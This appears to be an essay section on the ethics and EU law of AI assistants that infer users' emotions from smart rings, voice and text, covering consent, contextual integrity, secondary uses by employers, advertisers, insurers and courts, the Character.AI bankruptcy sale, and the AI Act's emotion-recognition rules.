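An assistant can tell its user what it sensed and how it responded without having had permission to sense or respond. Much of the thinking about permission comes from medicine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, consent is valid when someone capable of making the decision has the relevant information, understands it and agrees voluntarily. Doctors also normally ask for consent to a specific treatment, not to whatever they think best, and patients can change their minds.

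These conditions are stricter in some cases than in others. A busy nurse doesn't owe patients a long explanation of the tiny risks of a clean needle. Roughly, the conditions are stricter when the procedure is riskier, the part of the body is more private, or the practitioner has a conflict of interest and little supervision. A sensor ring is physically harmless, but the company behind an assistant may profit from what it infers, and nobody supervises each conversation. So a casual yes may be enough to let the assistant use a slightly gentler tone, but not to let it keep a permanent record of someone's moods.

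### Understanding what a company may infer later

Users can easily understand that a ring measures their pulse, but it is much harder for them to understand what a company could infer from a year of readings. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, Nissenbaum (2011) argues that clearer privacy policies can't solve this problem, because consent assumes that people can understand all the relevant facts when they agree. With sensing, some of those facts don't exist yet, since a later model may find patterns in old readings that nobody knew to look for. Zhao and colleagues consider it a strength of their agent that it can reach conclusions users may not have reached themselves. Someone who hasn't noticed that anxiety stops them from sending drafts to colleagues can hardly agree in advance to let an assistant infer it.

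But patients rarely understand everything they consent to either. Bromwich and Millum (2013) argue that consent can be valid even if a person doesn't understand everything the other party ought to disclose. People also give valid consent to early trials of drugs whose side effects nobody knows.

The comparison with drug trials is limited because a company that runs an assistant can choose what to infer, whereas a drug company can't choose a drug's side effects. The assistant's company could promise to use sleep data only for suggestions about timing, and to ask again before using them for anything else. Users could then consent to a specific use without having to predict what future models will do. Asking before every inference would be impractical for an app like EmBot, which checks for stress about 50 times a day, but asking once for each purpose seems manageable.

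Some people want continuing control over their data, which a better consent form alone doesn't give them. UC San Diego's *In the Digital Health Era, Can We Do Better* describes focus groups in which 19 people discussed consent to health research. They wanted to know who could see their data and what would happen if something went wrong, and to choose how much control they kept over time. Such control is difficult with assistants because people can know about the sensing and still not know what it has changed, as Wei and colleagues found.

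### Can users refuse?

Someone who links a smart ring to an assistant decides once to share every later heartbeat, whereas someone who types can choose what to reveal in each sentence. Because ring users can't hold back individual readings, they depend heavily on being able to withdraw consent. Inside Privacy's *Updated EDPB Guidelines on Consent and Implications for Cookies* reports that Europe's data protection regulators think withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. But withdrawing may only stop new readings. The company would also have to delete the inferences it had already made, and it couldn't easily remove their influence from a model it had trained on them.

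Refusing can also leave users worse off, for example if an assistant works only for people who share their ring data. Some philosophers think that people can't consent voluntarily when all their alternatives are bad, as when a poor patient can get a life-saving drug only by joining an unpleasant trial. But a rich patient whose only life-saving drug has nasty side effects has no good alternative either, and doctors are still permitted to treat that patient. One proposed solution is that consent is involuntary only when the offer itself unfairly takes options away, as when a robber says "your money or your life".

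On that view, a sleep coach may require sleep data because it can't coach anyone without them, but an assistant shouldn't require a pulse reading to draft emails, which it could easily do without one. JD Supra explains that, under the European guidelines, a company that tells people to consent or not use its service can't defend itself by saying they could use a competitor's. Refusing is even harder when the user's employer is the one asking.

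### Asking someone who is already upset

An exhausted user may agree at one in the morning to link a smart ring just to get an email written. The company can't reliably screen out such users without first reading their state, which is what it needs their consent to do. A simple precaution is to ask during setup or the next day, and never in the middle of an emotional conversation. But companies shouldn't treat every distressed person as incapable of deciding, since hospitals routinely accept consent from people who are frightened and in pain.

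An assistant should stop sensing whenever a user asks, even if the user is in distress, but be slower to accept new permission from someone who is very upset. Medicine treats refusal and consent in a similar way. Doctors may not strap down a capable adult who refuses a beneficial operation because of a simple misunderstanding, and a patient's refusal often counts even when the same patient couldn't give valid consent. A designer might object that a request to stop reading the user's pulse comes from the distress and that the sensing should continue. But the assistant would lose little by stopping, since a user's words are far more informative than their pulse in a crisis. It also shouldn't record the withdrawal as a sign of distress, because that would turn the refusal into another reading of the user's state.

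Existing trials provide little evidence about such users. In the MEM-STRESS study, Shimgekar and colleagues obtained informed consent and told participants they could stop at any time. They excluded people who reported a mental health diagnosis or substantial distress, which was a sensible protection but left out the people whose consent is hardest to judge.

### Agreeing in advance

Users can avoid some of these problems by deciding while they are calm. Someone might tell the assistant, "If I've slept less than five hours, mention it before I send my manager anything." This is a specific instruction for a situation they can imagine, much like an advance directive in medicine.

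A user's permission can go out of date. They may have agreed to a reminder before their manager began bullying them, and may now find it infuriating. The assistant also changes, and permission for one model to mention that the user slept little doesn't obviously cover a successor that infers far more from the same data. The company should therefore ask again after a major change.

The hardest case is a user who asks the assistant to ignore their later objections. For some people with bipolar disorder, sleeping much less is an early sign of mania, during which they may feel wonderful and reject help. Some psychiatric patients sign directives in advance about their treatment during such episodes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that people may be able to waive some consent rights, such as hearing about every risk, but perhaps not others, such as revoking consent to a bodily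 intrusion. Wearing a sleep-tracking ring is a minor intrusion, so this doesn't settle the matter. But a psychiatrist can examine a patient before overriding an objection, while an assistant that sees a low sleep figure may be dealing with a new parent rather than someone who is manic. The assistant should therefore stop sensing when told to. The user could still arrange beforehand for it to ask the next day whether to resume, or to tell a chosen friend that it has stopped.

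### People read each other without asking

People don't need permission to notice that a friend looks exhausted, so it seems that assistants don't need permission to read their users' states either. Medical ethics offers some support for this argument. It is seriously wrong for a doctor to examine a patient's testicles without consent, but a doctor may not need consent to look at a mole on the patient's cheek from across the desk.

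The argument is weakest for bodily signals. A friend can see someone's face but not their pulse, and people can control their expressions more easily than their pulse. This objection doesn't apply to text, which the user sends deliberately, and it applies only partly to voice.

Permanent records are a problem with every channel. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, points out that ten people glancing into your shopping trolley on ten occasions differs from one party recording it every time. A company could meet this objection by storing nothing. An objection based on scale would be harder to meet, because comparing millions of people reveals connections that no friend would guess. The American retailer Target, for instance, used purchase records to work out which customers were pregnant. Deleting one user's data would not remove what a company had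 learned from everyone else's.

Salespeople also read their customers, so commercial interest is less distinctive of assistants. But customers expect this from a salesperson and can be guarded. It is harder to stay guarded with an assistant, because the same person may ask it about buying a mattress and about a failing marriage in one evening. People who read one another can also be read in return. Nissenbaum notes that a video camera removes this reciprocity. An assistant that reads a user's state from a smart ring removes it too.

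The comparison with friends therefore justifies reading some signals more than others. A user who writes "I can't face Monday" presumably wants the assistant to take that into account, so it doesn't need to ask permission first. A voice assistant that responds kindly to crying and keeps no record does roughly what a friend would do. Reading a user's pulse goes well beyond what a friend would do and needs permission.

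### Contextual integrity

A use of data can seem wrong even when the person has permitted it. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) explains this with a theory that draws on Michael Walzer's idea that different spheres of social life have their own rules. The theory defines privacy as information flowing in ways that suit the setting, rather than as secrecy. A patient loses no privacy by telling a doctor about symptoms, but would lose some if the doctor told the patient's employer. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* describes the theory as perhaps the dominant one among policy-oriented scholars in law and computer science.

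To judge a flow of information, Nissenbaum specifies five things about it. The last of them, the transmission principle, is the condition under which the information moves, such as consent, confidentiality or a legal requirement. The ring's data might flow in these two ways:

| | Sleep tracking | The resignation email |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it is about | The user | The user |
| Sender | The ring | The sleep app |
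| Recipient | The sleep app | The assistant's company |
| Type of information | Hours of sleep, pulse | Signs of possible distress |
| Transmission principle | The user agreed, to follow their sleep | The user linked the ring but never discussed this use |

Four of the five have changed, although the measurements are identical. Nissenbaum rejects the assumption, which companies often make, that if they hold data legitimately, they may infer whatever they like from them. If the norms of a setting allow a company to know something only when the user states it, inferring it instead isn't acceptable. She also suggests that it may be reasonable to restrict raw data because of what they can reveal, so that records of vitamin purchases would get some of the protection people expect for information about a pregnancy.

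Consent is only one possible transmission principle, so under the theory a flow of information can be wrong even if the user agreed to it, or acceptable even if they didn't. For example, doctors may report an infectious disease to health officials without the patient's consent, because this serves the purposes of healthcare.

The theory is harder to apply to assistants because it starts by favouring established norms, and few exist for them. Nissenbaum concedes that many new practices have no clear precedent, and proposes judging them by people's interests, by ethical and political values, and by the purposes of the setting. But a general assistant is used in many settings. Someone may use the same account to talk about grief at night and work on a spreadsheet in the morning, so information can move between settings without being passed to anyone else. Nissenbaum has come to think that the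 theory may also need to specify how information is used. In the resignation case, that would distinguish using the sleep data to suggest going to bed earlier from using them to argue against leaving the job.

### A right to mental privacy

Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis argued in *The Right to Privacy* (1890) that the law lets people decide how much of their "thoughts, sentiments, and emotions" to share. Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno (2017) proposed a human right to mental privacy, mainly to protect the data collected by devices that record brain activity. One argument for extending this right to emotion sensing is that people need to be able to get furious with their manager, consider resigning and drop the idea without anyone knowing. Another is that users can waive a consent-based protection with a tap, whereas a right could set limits that apply even if they agree to sensing.

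One objection is that bodily data are not thoughts. A pulse of 74 doesn't show what someone thinks of their manager, and bodily signals don't even reliably distinguish fear from excitement. A chat history reveals far more of what a person thinks, so a right that protected pulse data but not chats would protect the wrong data.

Supporters can answer that it is intrusive to draw conclusions about someone's mind and act on them, even when the evidence is poor. *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?* (2026) makes the related point that current rules cover whether and where companies may use emotion recognition, but not who has the final say about what a reading means. It argues that users should be able to correct or reject the emotion a device attributes to them, and to learn how confident the system was.

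A right to challenge these inferences would help with errors, but it could conflict with privacy. A user who corrects "distressed" to "excited about a new job" gives the company more information than it got from the ring. Users should therefore be able to reject an inference without supplying a better one. The most defensible version of the right would cover inferences about the mind from any source, including text, but exclude ordinary sleep tracking.

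### How perceived empathy affects disclosure

Sensing could also make an assistant seem more understanding, which may lead users to confide in it more, so agreeing to share a pulse may lead them to share much else. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens with ordinary chatbots. In the summer of 2025, they interviewed 21 people in the United States who had all used chatbots for therapy or companionship, among other things. They left privacy out of the recruitment materials to avoid attracting people who were especially worried about it.

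Most participants thought that a chatbot couldn't share their feelings or care about them. Almost all (defined in the paper as 16 to 20 of the 21) still said that they revealed more when a chatbot seemed empathic. Some described grief or trauma. They valued chatbots that understood their situation, acknowledged their feelings and gave useful advice. One participant found it easier to confide in a program because its lack of genuine empathy made the conversation less embarrassing. Reminding users that they are talking to a machine may therefore do little to make them more careful.

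Most took no steps to protect themselves. A few avoided voice conversations because they found it easier to get carried away in them. A few others assumed that an empathic chatbot would protect their data better because they thought its makers would prioritize security. A warm manner isn't evidence of good security, so an assistant that adapts its tone to a user's distress could make its privacy protections seem stronger than they are.

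The study can't show how much empathy increases disclosure because it relied on participants' memories, had no comparison group and recruited only people who had already perceived empathy in a chatbot. None of its findings concerned bodily sensing. Still, they give designers a reason to follow Cao and colleagues' recommendation that a chatbot not treat a request for more empathy as permission to ask for more sensitive details. When someone wants to vent, the chatbot can respond to what they have already said.

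Participants also wanted control over where their disclosures reappeared. One had talked to a chatbot about his father's death and wanted a quick answer to something else later in the same chat, without the sympathy. He objected to being reminded of his father then, but not to the chatbot having the information.

### Disclosing a fact and accepting a score

Suppose a user tells the assistant, "I'm leaving in March. It is what it is." The assistant could store the date and also a negative feeling about work with an intensity of 0.7. *Memory Canonicalization* (Vadnere and Lonarkar, 2026) proposes a memory format with fields for whether a feeling is positive or negative, its intensity from 0 to 1, and its topic. The format is meant to make different language models interpret the same memory the same way.

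Vadnere and Lonarkar point out that someone who discloses a fact has not necessarily consented to a permanent, searchable score of their emotions. They recommend asking for separate consent to the score and letting users correct or delete it without deleting the fact. They tested the format only on synthetic memories and have not yet built these safeguards.

Leaving out the score is useful even though a model can infer the feeling again whenever it reads the sentence. A new inference can take account of what the user says today, which a stored score may not reflect. The format would also pass on mistakes easily. Vadnere and Lonarkar acknowledge that a wrong interpretation still serves their aim if every model reads it the same way. And a company can search scores much more easily than sentences, for example to list everyone whose distress about work exceeds 0.8.

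### Children, impaired capacity and bystanders

Ecovis' *European Data Protection Board adopts guidelines on consent under the GDPR* explains that European guidelines on children's data rely on consent that a parent gives or authorises. This works reasonably well when parents are protecting a child from a company, but less well when the parent wants to see the readings. A teenager who expects a parent to learn of every bad night may stop confiding in the assistant, just as patients who fear exposure may lie to their doctors. A child's refusal should therefore count even when a parent has agreed, and the company should ask again as the child grows up.

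People with dementia may benefit more than most from sensing, because some can no longer say how they feel, but they may also forget that they agreed to it. The ability to consent comes in degrees, and help can increase it. Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025), in *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, discuss how language models might support patients' decisions. An assistant that helped someone decide whether to let it monitor them would have a conflict of interest, so a relative or carer should be involved. If the person can't decide even with help, someone with the authority to act for them could agree to limited sensing, but if the person takes off a sensor such as a wristband, that should still be treated as a refusal.

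Bystanders often don't get the chance to consent to having their states read. If a user's partner shouts "Just send it!" from the kitchen, a voice assistant may process the partner's anger along with the user's, and the user can't consent on the partner's behalf. The assistant could discard other voices before inferring anything, but it would have to process them briefly to tell them apart from the user's. A smart ring avoids this problem because it measures only its wearer. But if the user pastes in their manager's last three emails and asks what mood the manager is in, the assistant will be reading the emotions of someone who hasn't consented.

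## Who else could use the readings?

Suppose the user in the resignation case lets the assistant read the ring's data, and the assistant stores the note "distressed, considering resignation". The user's manager would want to see it. So might a recruitment agency that advertises with the assistant's company, or an insurer that sells cover against lost income. Privacy lawyers call this secondary use, which means using data for a purpose other than the one the company collected it for. Secondary use can also happen within the company, for example if its advertising department uses the data.

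A reading of distress could be valuable to many people besides the user:

| Who gets it | What they could gain | What the user could lose |
|---|---|---|
| The company's advertising arm | A better moment to sell something | Money spent when they were easiest to persuade |
| An employer | Early warning that someone may leave | A promotion, or the chance to change their mind in private |
| A school | Notice that a pupil is struggling | A reputation as a problem pupil after one bad week |
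| An insurer | A better guess at who will make a claim | Affordable cover |
| A court | Evidence of someone's state on a given night | Control over what comes out in a dispute |
| A buyer of the company | Years of records about its users | The protection of the first company's promises |
| A thief | Material for blackmail | Money and secrecy |

### Selling to people at the right moment

In 2017, the newspaper *The Australian* obtained a 23-page internal Facebook document. BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Created A Report That Described How Advertisers Could Target Insecure Teenagers* explains that the document described how algorithms could work out from young people's posts and contacts when they felt "stressed", "useless" or "a failure". Advertisers could then reach users as young as 14 when they needed "a confidence boost".

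Facebook called the story misleading in *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting*. It said that it offered no tools for targeting people by emotional state, and that the analysis used anonymous, aggregated data and was never used to target adverts. It also admitted that the research hadn't gone through its usual review. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, renewed the allegation before the US Senate in 2025, and the company, by then called Meta, denied it again, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

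The document describes what advertisers could do, so it isn't evidence that any of them did it. But aggregating the data protects people less than it might seem to, because advertisers can target a group's mood without identifying anyone. If an analysis found that teenagers as a group felt worst on Sunday evenings, an advertiser could buy more adverts then.

Advertisers can also profit from readings that are too inaccurate to help the user. The 80% stress detector from the earlier example was right in only 31% of its alerts when users were stressed a tenth of the time. If 3% of stressed people buy a product after seeing an advert, compared with 1% of everyone else, a thousand adverts shown at random would produce 12 sales, while a thousand shown after alerts would produce about 16. The advertiser would sell a third more, although most of the people it targeted wouldn't be stressed. Showing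 the advert to someone who isn't stressed costs it almost nothing, so it has little reason to wait for a better detector.

A more detailed record would be more useful to an advertiser. In July 2026, the US patent office published an application from Meta for a system that monitors a person's speech throughout the day using smart glasses, a phone, a watch or a home speaker. The Hacker News (2026) explains that an AI model would infer emotions from the person's words, tone, pace, sighs and laughs. It would link each inference to a time, place and activity, and could add pupil size, blink rate and the posts the person viewed. In one example, the user learns from the system that they sigh most before bed and are happiest with friends. The Next Web (2026) adds that the system could relate mood to when someone takes medication.

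Meta has applied for a patent but has announced no such device, and companies often file for ideas they never build. The application describes the system as a help to the user, partly as a fitness coach, and doesn't establish that Meta plans to use the log for advertising. Still, all three of its independent claims, those that don't rely on other claims, cover emotional analysis without any coaching. If Meta built the system, the same log could serve many other purposes.

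### Smiling for the software

Employers have already used such readings. For *Emotion AI at Work* (2023), Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi interviewed 15 American workers in 2021. Six knew that their employers used emotion AI, software that infers how people feel. The other nine imagined that existing monitoring, such as security cameras, could also read their emotions.

One customer service worker said that if the software rated her as not perky enough during a call, she got a whispered message to smile more. A teacher whose face and voice were analysed during online lessons had to control both to hide her dislike of an automated lesson plan. Her employer told teachers that they weren't expressing themselves the right way and might not be rehired.

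The sociologist Arlie Hochschild used the term emotional labour for this kind of effort, in which people produce or suppress feelings because their job requires it. Waiters and nurses did it long before emotion AI. Roemmich and colleagues found that workers also did it to keep their feelings private, since a steady smile reveals little. Software meant to detect the feelings behind the smile threatens that protection and makes workers perform for longer, with fewer breaks, which the customer service worker said drained her.

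Workers would find it even harder to mask their pulse if the employer used a ring or wristband. Another teacher expected that wearing a device that could report her anger would make her angry and probably raise her blood pressure. The device would then detect a state it had caused.

The readings could put people's jobs at risk as well as make them uncomfortable. At one call centre, a performance review that drew on video-based readings suggested an employee was dissatisfied, and managers began to doubt whether that person could do the job. A healthcare aide described a colleague whose employer raised her negative emotions with her, and who felt forced to explain them by revealing that she was pregnant. The employer later told her to improve or quit, and she left. The software may well have been right that she felt bad, but the employer gained a reason to criticise her, and she lost control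 over when to disclose her pregnancy.

These interviews can't show how common such events are. Only six people had knowingly experienced the technology, some of the worst stories were about colleagues, and the employers didn't give their side. A larger survey found similar worries, though mostly about hypothetical uses. Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues (2023) analysed written answers from 395 American adults, who expected either to conform, for instance by managing the feelings they displayed, or to refuse, for instance by quitting. People often say they would quit over things they end up tolerating, so the prediction that they would conform is probably more accurate.

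Some workers see advantages, such as support for their well-being. But according to an article from the University of Michigan School of Information, a third of respondents saw no benefit to themselves, and those who saw some had serious concerns. Workers said trying to get favourable readings from the system distracted them and made their work worse. In another article from the school, a person with several health conditions expected that knowing about the analysis would "ironically have a negative effect on my mental health".

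Tech Brew reports that emotion monitoring is spreading to white-collar jobs, although the EU has banned it at work except for medical or safety reasons. An AI assistant would be a convenient way to introduce it, because many people use one that their employer pays for. If the user in the resignation case wrote the email on a work account, and the employer could see the assistant's notes, the manager might learn of the resignation before the user had decided to send the email. The manager could respond with a pay rise or quietly give the next big project to someone else.

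### The bank that ranked its callers by anger

A company can also share readings internally without the person knowing they exist. Budapest Bank recorded its customer service calls, and every night software searched the new recordings for keywords and guessed each caller's emotional state. It then ranked callers by how likely they were to be angry or dissatisfied, and staff used the ranking to choose whom to call back. The system kept the results with the recordings for 45 days. These details come from the Hungarian data protection authority's summary, *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (EDPB, 2022).

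The bank hoped to prevent complaints, and some angry customers may have welcomed a call. But the bank hadn't told callers about the analysis or given them a way to object. Its own assessment had found that the processing posed a high risk to people's rights, yet it hadn't put its written safeguards into practice. In February 2022, the authority ordered the bank to stop analysing customers' emotions and fined it about €650,000. A court later upheld the decision, according to Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025).

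The bank also used the results to rate its call staff, as the law firm CMS explains in *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine for the use of AI voice*. So a customer who shouted about an overdraft fee could have affected the rating of an employee who had nothing to do with the fee. Neither had any reason to expect this when the customer called.

### Insurers, courts and thieves

Some life insurers offer discounts to customers who share data from a fitness tracker. Insurers gain because people who exercise and sleep well tend to cost them less. But if most healthy customers share their data, refusing starts to look like a sign of bad health, and people who want to keep their sleep data private pay more. An insurer that also had access to an assistant's notes might charge a customer extra for recorded "distress" that came from caring for a newborn.

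Courts can demand data that a company would never have sold. In a Connecticut murder case, prosecutors used data from the victim's Fitbit, which had recorded her moving after the time her husband said an intruder had killed her. A jury convicted him in 2022. That was a good use of movement data, but a note about someone's feelings is much weaker evidence. If a user resigns and later sues, claiming that bullying forced them out, the employer's lawyers might ask for the assistant's notes and argue that the user was merely short of sleep. The notes could also help the user if they recorded months of worsening sleep since the bullying began. A company can't keep a promise of confidentiality if a court orders it to hand over the records.

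Thieves could steal the readings and use them for blackmail. In 2020, a criminal who had obtained patient records from Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, emailed patients and demanded money to keep their records secret. Users can't change a stolen history of bad nights and angry conversations the way they can change a stolen password. Even inaccurate readings could be used this way, because a false note that someone is unstable could be as embarrassing as a true one if it reached their employer.

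### When the company goes bankrupt

A company can also lose control of its users' data by running out of money. Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and planned to auction its platform. The planned sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them belonging to minors (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). Users had discussed self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts with characters that posed as therapists. The data also included the company's risk scores for users it had flagged. Those scores are similar to a stored note about a user's distress, although Character.AI didn't measure anyone's pulse.

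Forty-two attorneys general, from 41 states and the District of Columbia, objected that the buyer wouldn't have to follow the existing privacy policy or honour requests to delete data. They also argued that the buyer could pass the data to a new owner without telling users, the states or the court (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Chat Sale*, 2026). The lead bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, was formed one day before Character.AI chose its bid, though Character.AI later disclosed that a New York investment firm was backing it.

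The attorneys general pointed to a sentence in Character.AI's privacy policy: "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." Bot Mutiny points out that the safeguard in bankruptcy law applies only if a company has promised not to transfer users' data, and that Character.AI's policy did the opposite. A promise not to sell data can therefore leave a company free to transfer the data with the whole business, even though many users would take it to mean that their chats would stay with the company. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, reported that the deal with Smirks and Pangs depended on a court order allowing the transfer without asking users again.

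On 2 December, the company announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid of over $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), it denied selling user data to a "data buyer". It said the data would move with the platform so that people could keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, but that it would not transfer the accounts and data of under-18s. The court must still approve the sale, and a hearing is scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

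Moving the data instead of deleting it can serve users who want to keep talking to the same characters. Excluding minors also meets one of the states' main objections. But the company announced no binding limits on what the buyer may do with adults' data, only that the buyer is committed to high privacy standards. The court could require both a continuing service and a restriction on reusing the data.

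The same problem would be worse if the company being sold had stored years of bodily readings. Its users would have chosen it partly because they trusted it, and the buyer might draw new inferences from the old readings.

### Are inaccurate readings less harmful?

Emotion readings are often wrong, so people might seem to have little to fear from others seeing them. If software flagged workers at random, their employer would learn nothing about who was unhappy. An unreliable tool also gives people some deniability, since they can blame the software if it flags them.

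This protects workers only if the employer ignores the tool, and an employer who thought it was useless would hardly pay for it. Suppose that 100 of a company's 1,000 workers are unhappy in their jobs, and that the company stops promoting anyone its software flags. Here is what would happen with the 80% detector and with one that has 99% sensitivity and specificity:

| | 80% detector | 99% detector |
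|---|---|---|
| Unhappy workers correctly flagged | 80 | 99 |
| Contented workers wrongly flagged | 180 | 9 |

The better detector saves 171 contented workers from an undeserved penalty, but it exposes 19 more unhappy ones, who may have been doing their jobs well. An immigration officer interviewed by Roemmich and colleagues feared that emotion AI could identify officers who silently disagreed with new policies and put their jobs at risk. He would be safer with a less accurate detector, as long as it didn't wrongly flag him.

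The effort of masking depends even less on accuracy. People who believe a camera is reading their faces will manage their expressions whether or not it can. Corvite and colleagues similarly argue that some of the harms would persist even if developers fixed the problems with accuracy and bias.

Inaccurate readings are therefore usually worse for people when someone uses them to make decisions about individuals. But improving a detector doesn't answer an objection to surveillance, because a correct reading can reveal something the recipient had no right to know. The teacher who expected a monitoring device to make her angry said that software might show she was really happy at work, and that she didn't know that anybody needed to know that either.

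### When other people have a good reason to know

Sometimes other people need to know. A pilot who is falling asleep endangers the passengers, who can't see into the cockpit. Like a drowsy driver, the pilot may not notice. A system that detected drowsiness could wake the pilot or alert the other pilot. The passengers' interest in staying alive is much stronger than the pilot's interest in keeping drowsiness private. A production supervisor whom Roemmich and colleagues interviewed accepted a similar argument for detecting fatigue around dangerous machinery. But she didn't want software to detect anger, because people often misread her resting face as upset and she expected software to do the same.

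The argument for detecting fatigue depends on limiting the readings to that purpose. The system should detect drowsiness rather than mood, and the result should go to someone who can act on it in time. If an airline also used the readings to decide pay or promotions, pilots would have a reason to cover the camera or hide their tiredness, which would make flying less safe. The airline should also have to show that sensing adds to the benefit of limits on working hours, which reduce fatigue without monitoring anyone's body.

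Confidential care, and a way to stop flying for a while without losing a career, would probably prevent more harm than monitoring pilots for despair. Supporters of wider monitoring could cite the Germanwings crash of 2015, in which a co-pilot who had hidden a mental illness from his employer deliberately flew into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. They could argue that if safety justifies detecting fatigue, it also justifies detecting despair. But so few pilots ever intend to crash that nearly every alert would be false, and pilots who feared losing their licence over a low mood might avoid treatment.

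Most jobs don't involve this kind of danger. If the user in the resignation case works in an office, four hours' sleep might lead to a badly worded email or a mistake in a spreadsheet, which a colleague can correct. The manager has a legitimate interest in the quality of the work, and can judge it by looking at the work.

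## What do laws and company policies require?

Under the EU's AI Act, an employer that used the ring's data to find out that the user was distressed would probably be breaking the law. The ban wouldn't apply if the employer worked this out from the wording of the user's emails. If the user chose the assistant for personal use, the company behind it could use either source, subject to some conditions. These differences follow from how the Act defines emotion recognition.

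### Heartbeats count, but words don't

Under the Act, an emotion recognition system is an AI system meant to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data come from the technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* count heartbeats, gait, voice and keystrokes as biometric data, but not the content of written text. The definition therefore covers a system that infers anger from how a user types, but not one that infers it from what they type.

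The definition also leaves out physical states such as pain and fatigue, so it doesn't cover drowsiness detectors for pilots and drivers. In the resignation case, an assistant that used the ring's data to conclude that the user is distressed would be doing emotion recognition, but one that concluded the user is tired would not. The European Commission says that companies can't avoid the rules by calling anger an "attitude", but it doesn't say how to treat a readiness score or a measure of bodily strain. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that emotion and fatigue are hard to separate, and that it is unclear whether moods count. A company that wants to stay outside the rules has a reason to claim only that its ring detects strain. That claim would be closer to what a ring can measure, though many users would still take it as a statement about their feelings.

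The scope of the term "biometric data" is also unclear. Under the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, data are biometric only if they allow or confirm the unique identification of a person. The AI Act's definition lacks this condition, and the Commission's guidelines rely on that difference. But the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the Act's preamble says to interpret the term in light of the GDPR. If a court adopted the narrower reading, a ring whose pulse data couldn't identify anyone might fall outside the rules on emotion recognition. The guidelines aren't binding, so only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

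### The ban at work and in education

Since 2 February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Lawmakers cited doubts about the science and the power that employers and schools have over workers and students. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

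The exceptions are narrow. According to the European Commission's guidelines, therapeutic uses must involve certified medical devices, and an employer can't rely on the medical exception to monitor general stress or detect burnout. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, but not preventing theft. In an example close to the resignation case, the guidelines bar an employer from using a digital assistant to infer anxiety from measured stress levels unless the stress would create a specific danger, for instance around dangerous machines or chemicals. Even then, the employer may not use the data to judge the person's work.

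The same emotion-sensing software can be legal or illegal depending on whom it analyses and why. A call centre may not track its employees' anger from their voices, but that ban doesn't cover its customers. People can choose a language-learning app that senses their emotions, but a school can't require its students to use one. A call centre may analyse employees' emotions for their own training, as long as the results are never shared with anyone who assesses the employees and don't affect their jobs.

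The ban would therefore cover an employer's assistant that inferred distress from the ring. It would probably apply even though the user was at home late at night, because the guidelines treat any physical or virtual space where people do their assigned work as a workplace, and the Dutch data protection authority explicitly includes home working. The user's consent wouldn't change this, since the ban has no exception for it. The inference would be illegal even if the assistant used it to kindly suggest sleeping on the decision. But the assistant could mention the four hours of sleep without inferring an emotion, if data protection law allowed the employer's system to have that information.

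Some employees might want a work assistant that monitors their stress and tells nobody else. The training example suggests that private results could be acceptable, but the guidelines say that systems for assessing employees' well-being don't qualify for the medical exception. An employer offering such a feature would be taking a legal risk, even if its staff liked it.

The Future of Privacy Forum also discusses software that analyzes employees' faces during video calls to detect whether they intend to resign. The Act's definition of emotion recognition includes intentions, but the ban mentions only emotions. The Dutch authority thinks the ban covers both. The Commission's guidelines often mention the two together but never explain what an intention is. In practice, such software would probably also infer unhappiness, so the ban would apply even if it covers only emotions.

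### A personal assistant that reads the ring

Outside work and education, the Act generally allows emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of a smartwatch that uses data such as voice and heart rate to infer whether its wearer is sad, curious, happy or bored, then suggests ways to feel better. The draft treats the watch as high-risk even if only the wearer sees the results. A ring linked to an assistant would also be high-risk if the assistant's maker intended it to infer emotions.

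This condition could create a loophole, because the classification depends on the purpose that the provider sets. A company might advertise "personalised" replies and never mention feelings, while its model infers distress from the ring's data. The draft closes part of this loophole by treating connected systems as one when they serve a high-risk purpose together, so a company couldn't escape the classification by having one program read the pulse and another infer the emotion. But the Future of Privacy Forum finds it unclear whether the workplace ban covers systems that infer emotions only as a secondary function. The same doubt could arise here, because a general assistant does so many things that nearly any of them could count as secondary.

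The Commission published the draft in May 2026. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of the year, so the smartwatch example could still change.

Providers of these systems will have to manage risks, document how the systems work, keep logs, allow for human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, delayed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems on the market before the new date have to comply only if their makers substantially modify them afterwards. That gives companies a reason to launch early, although an assistant whose model changes every few months may not keep the exemption for long.

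Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, says the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management. Any standard for accuracy will have to specify whether a detector must match annotators' labels or what people say they feel.

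### Who informs a user at home?

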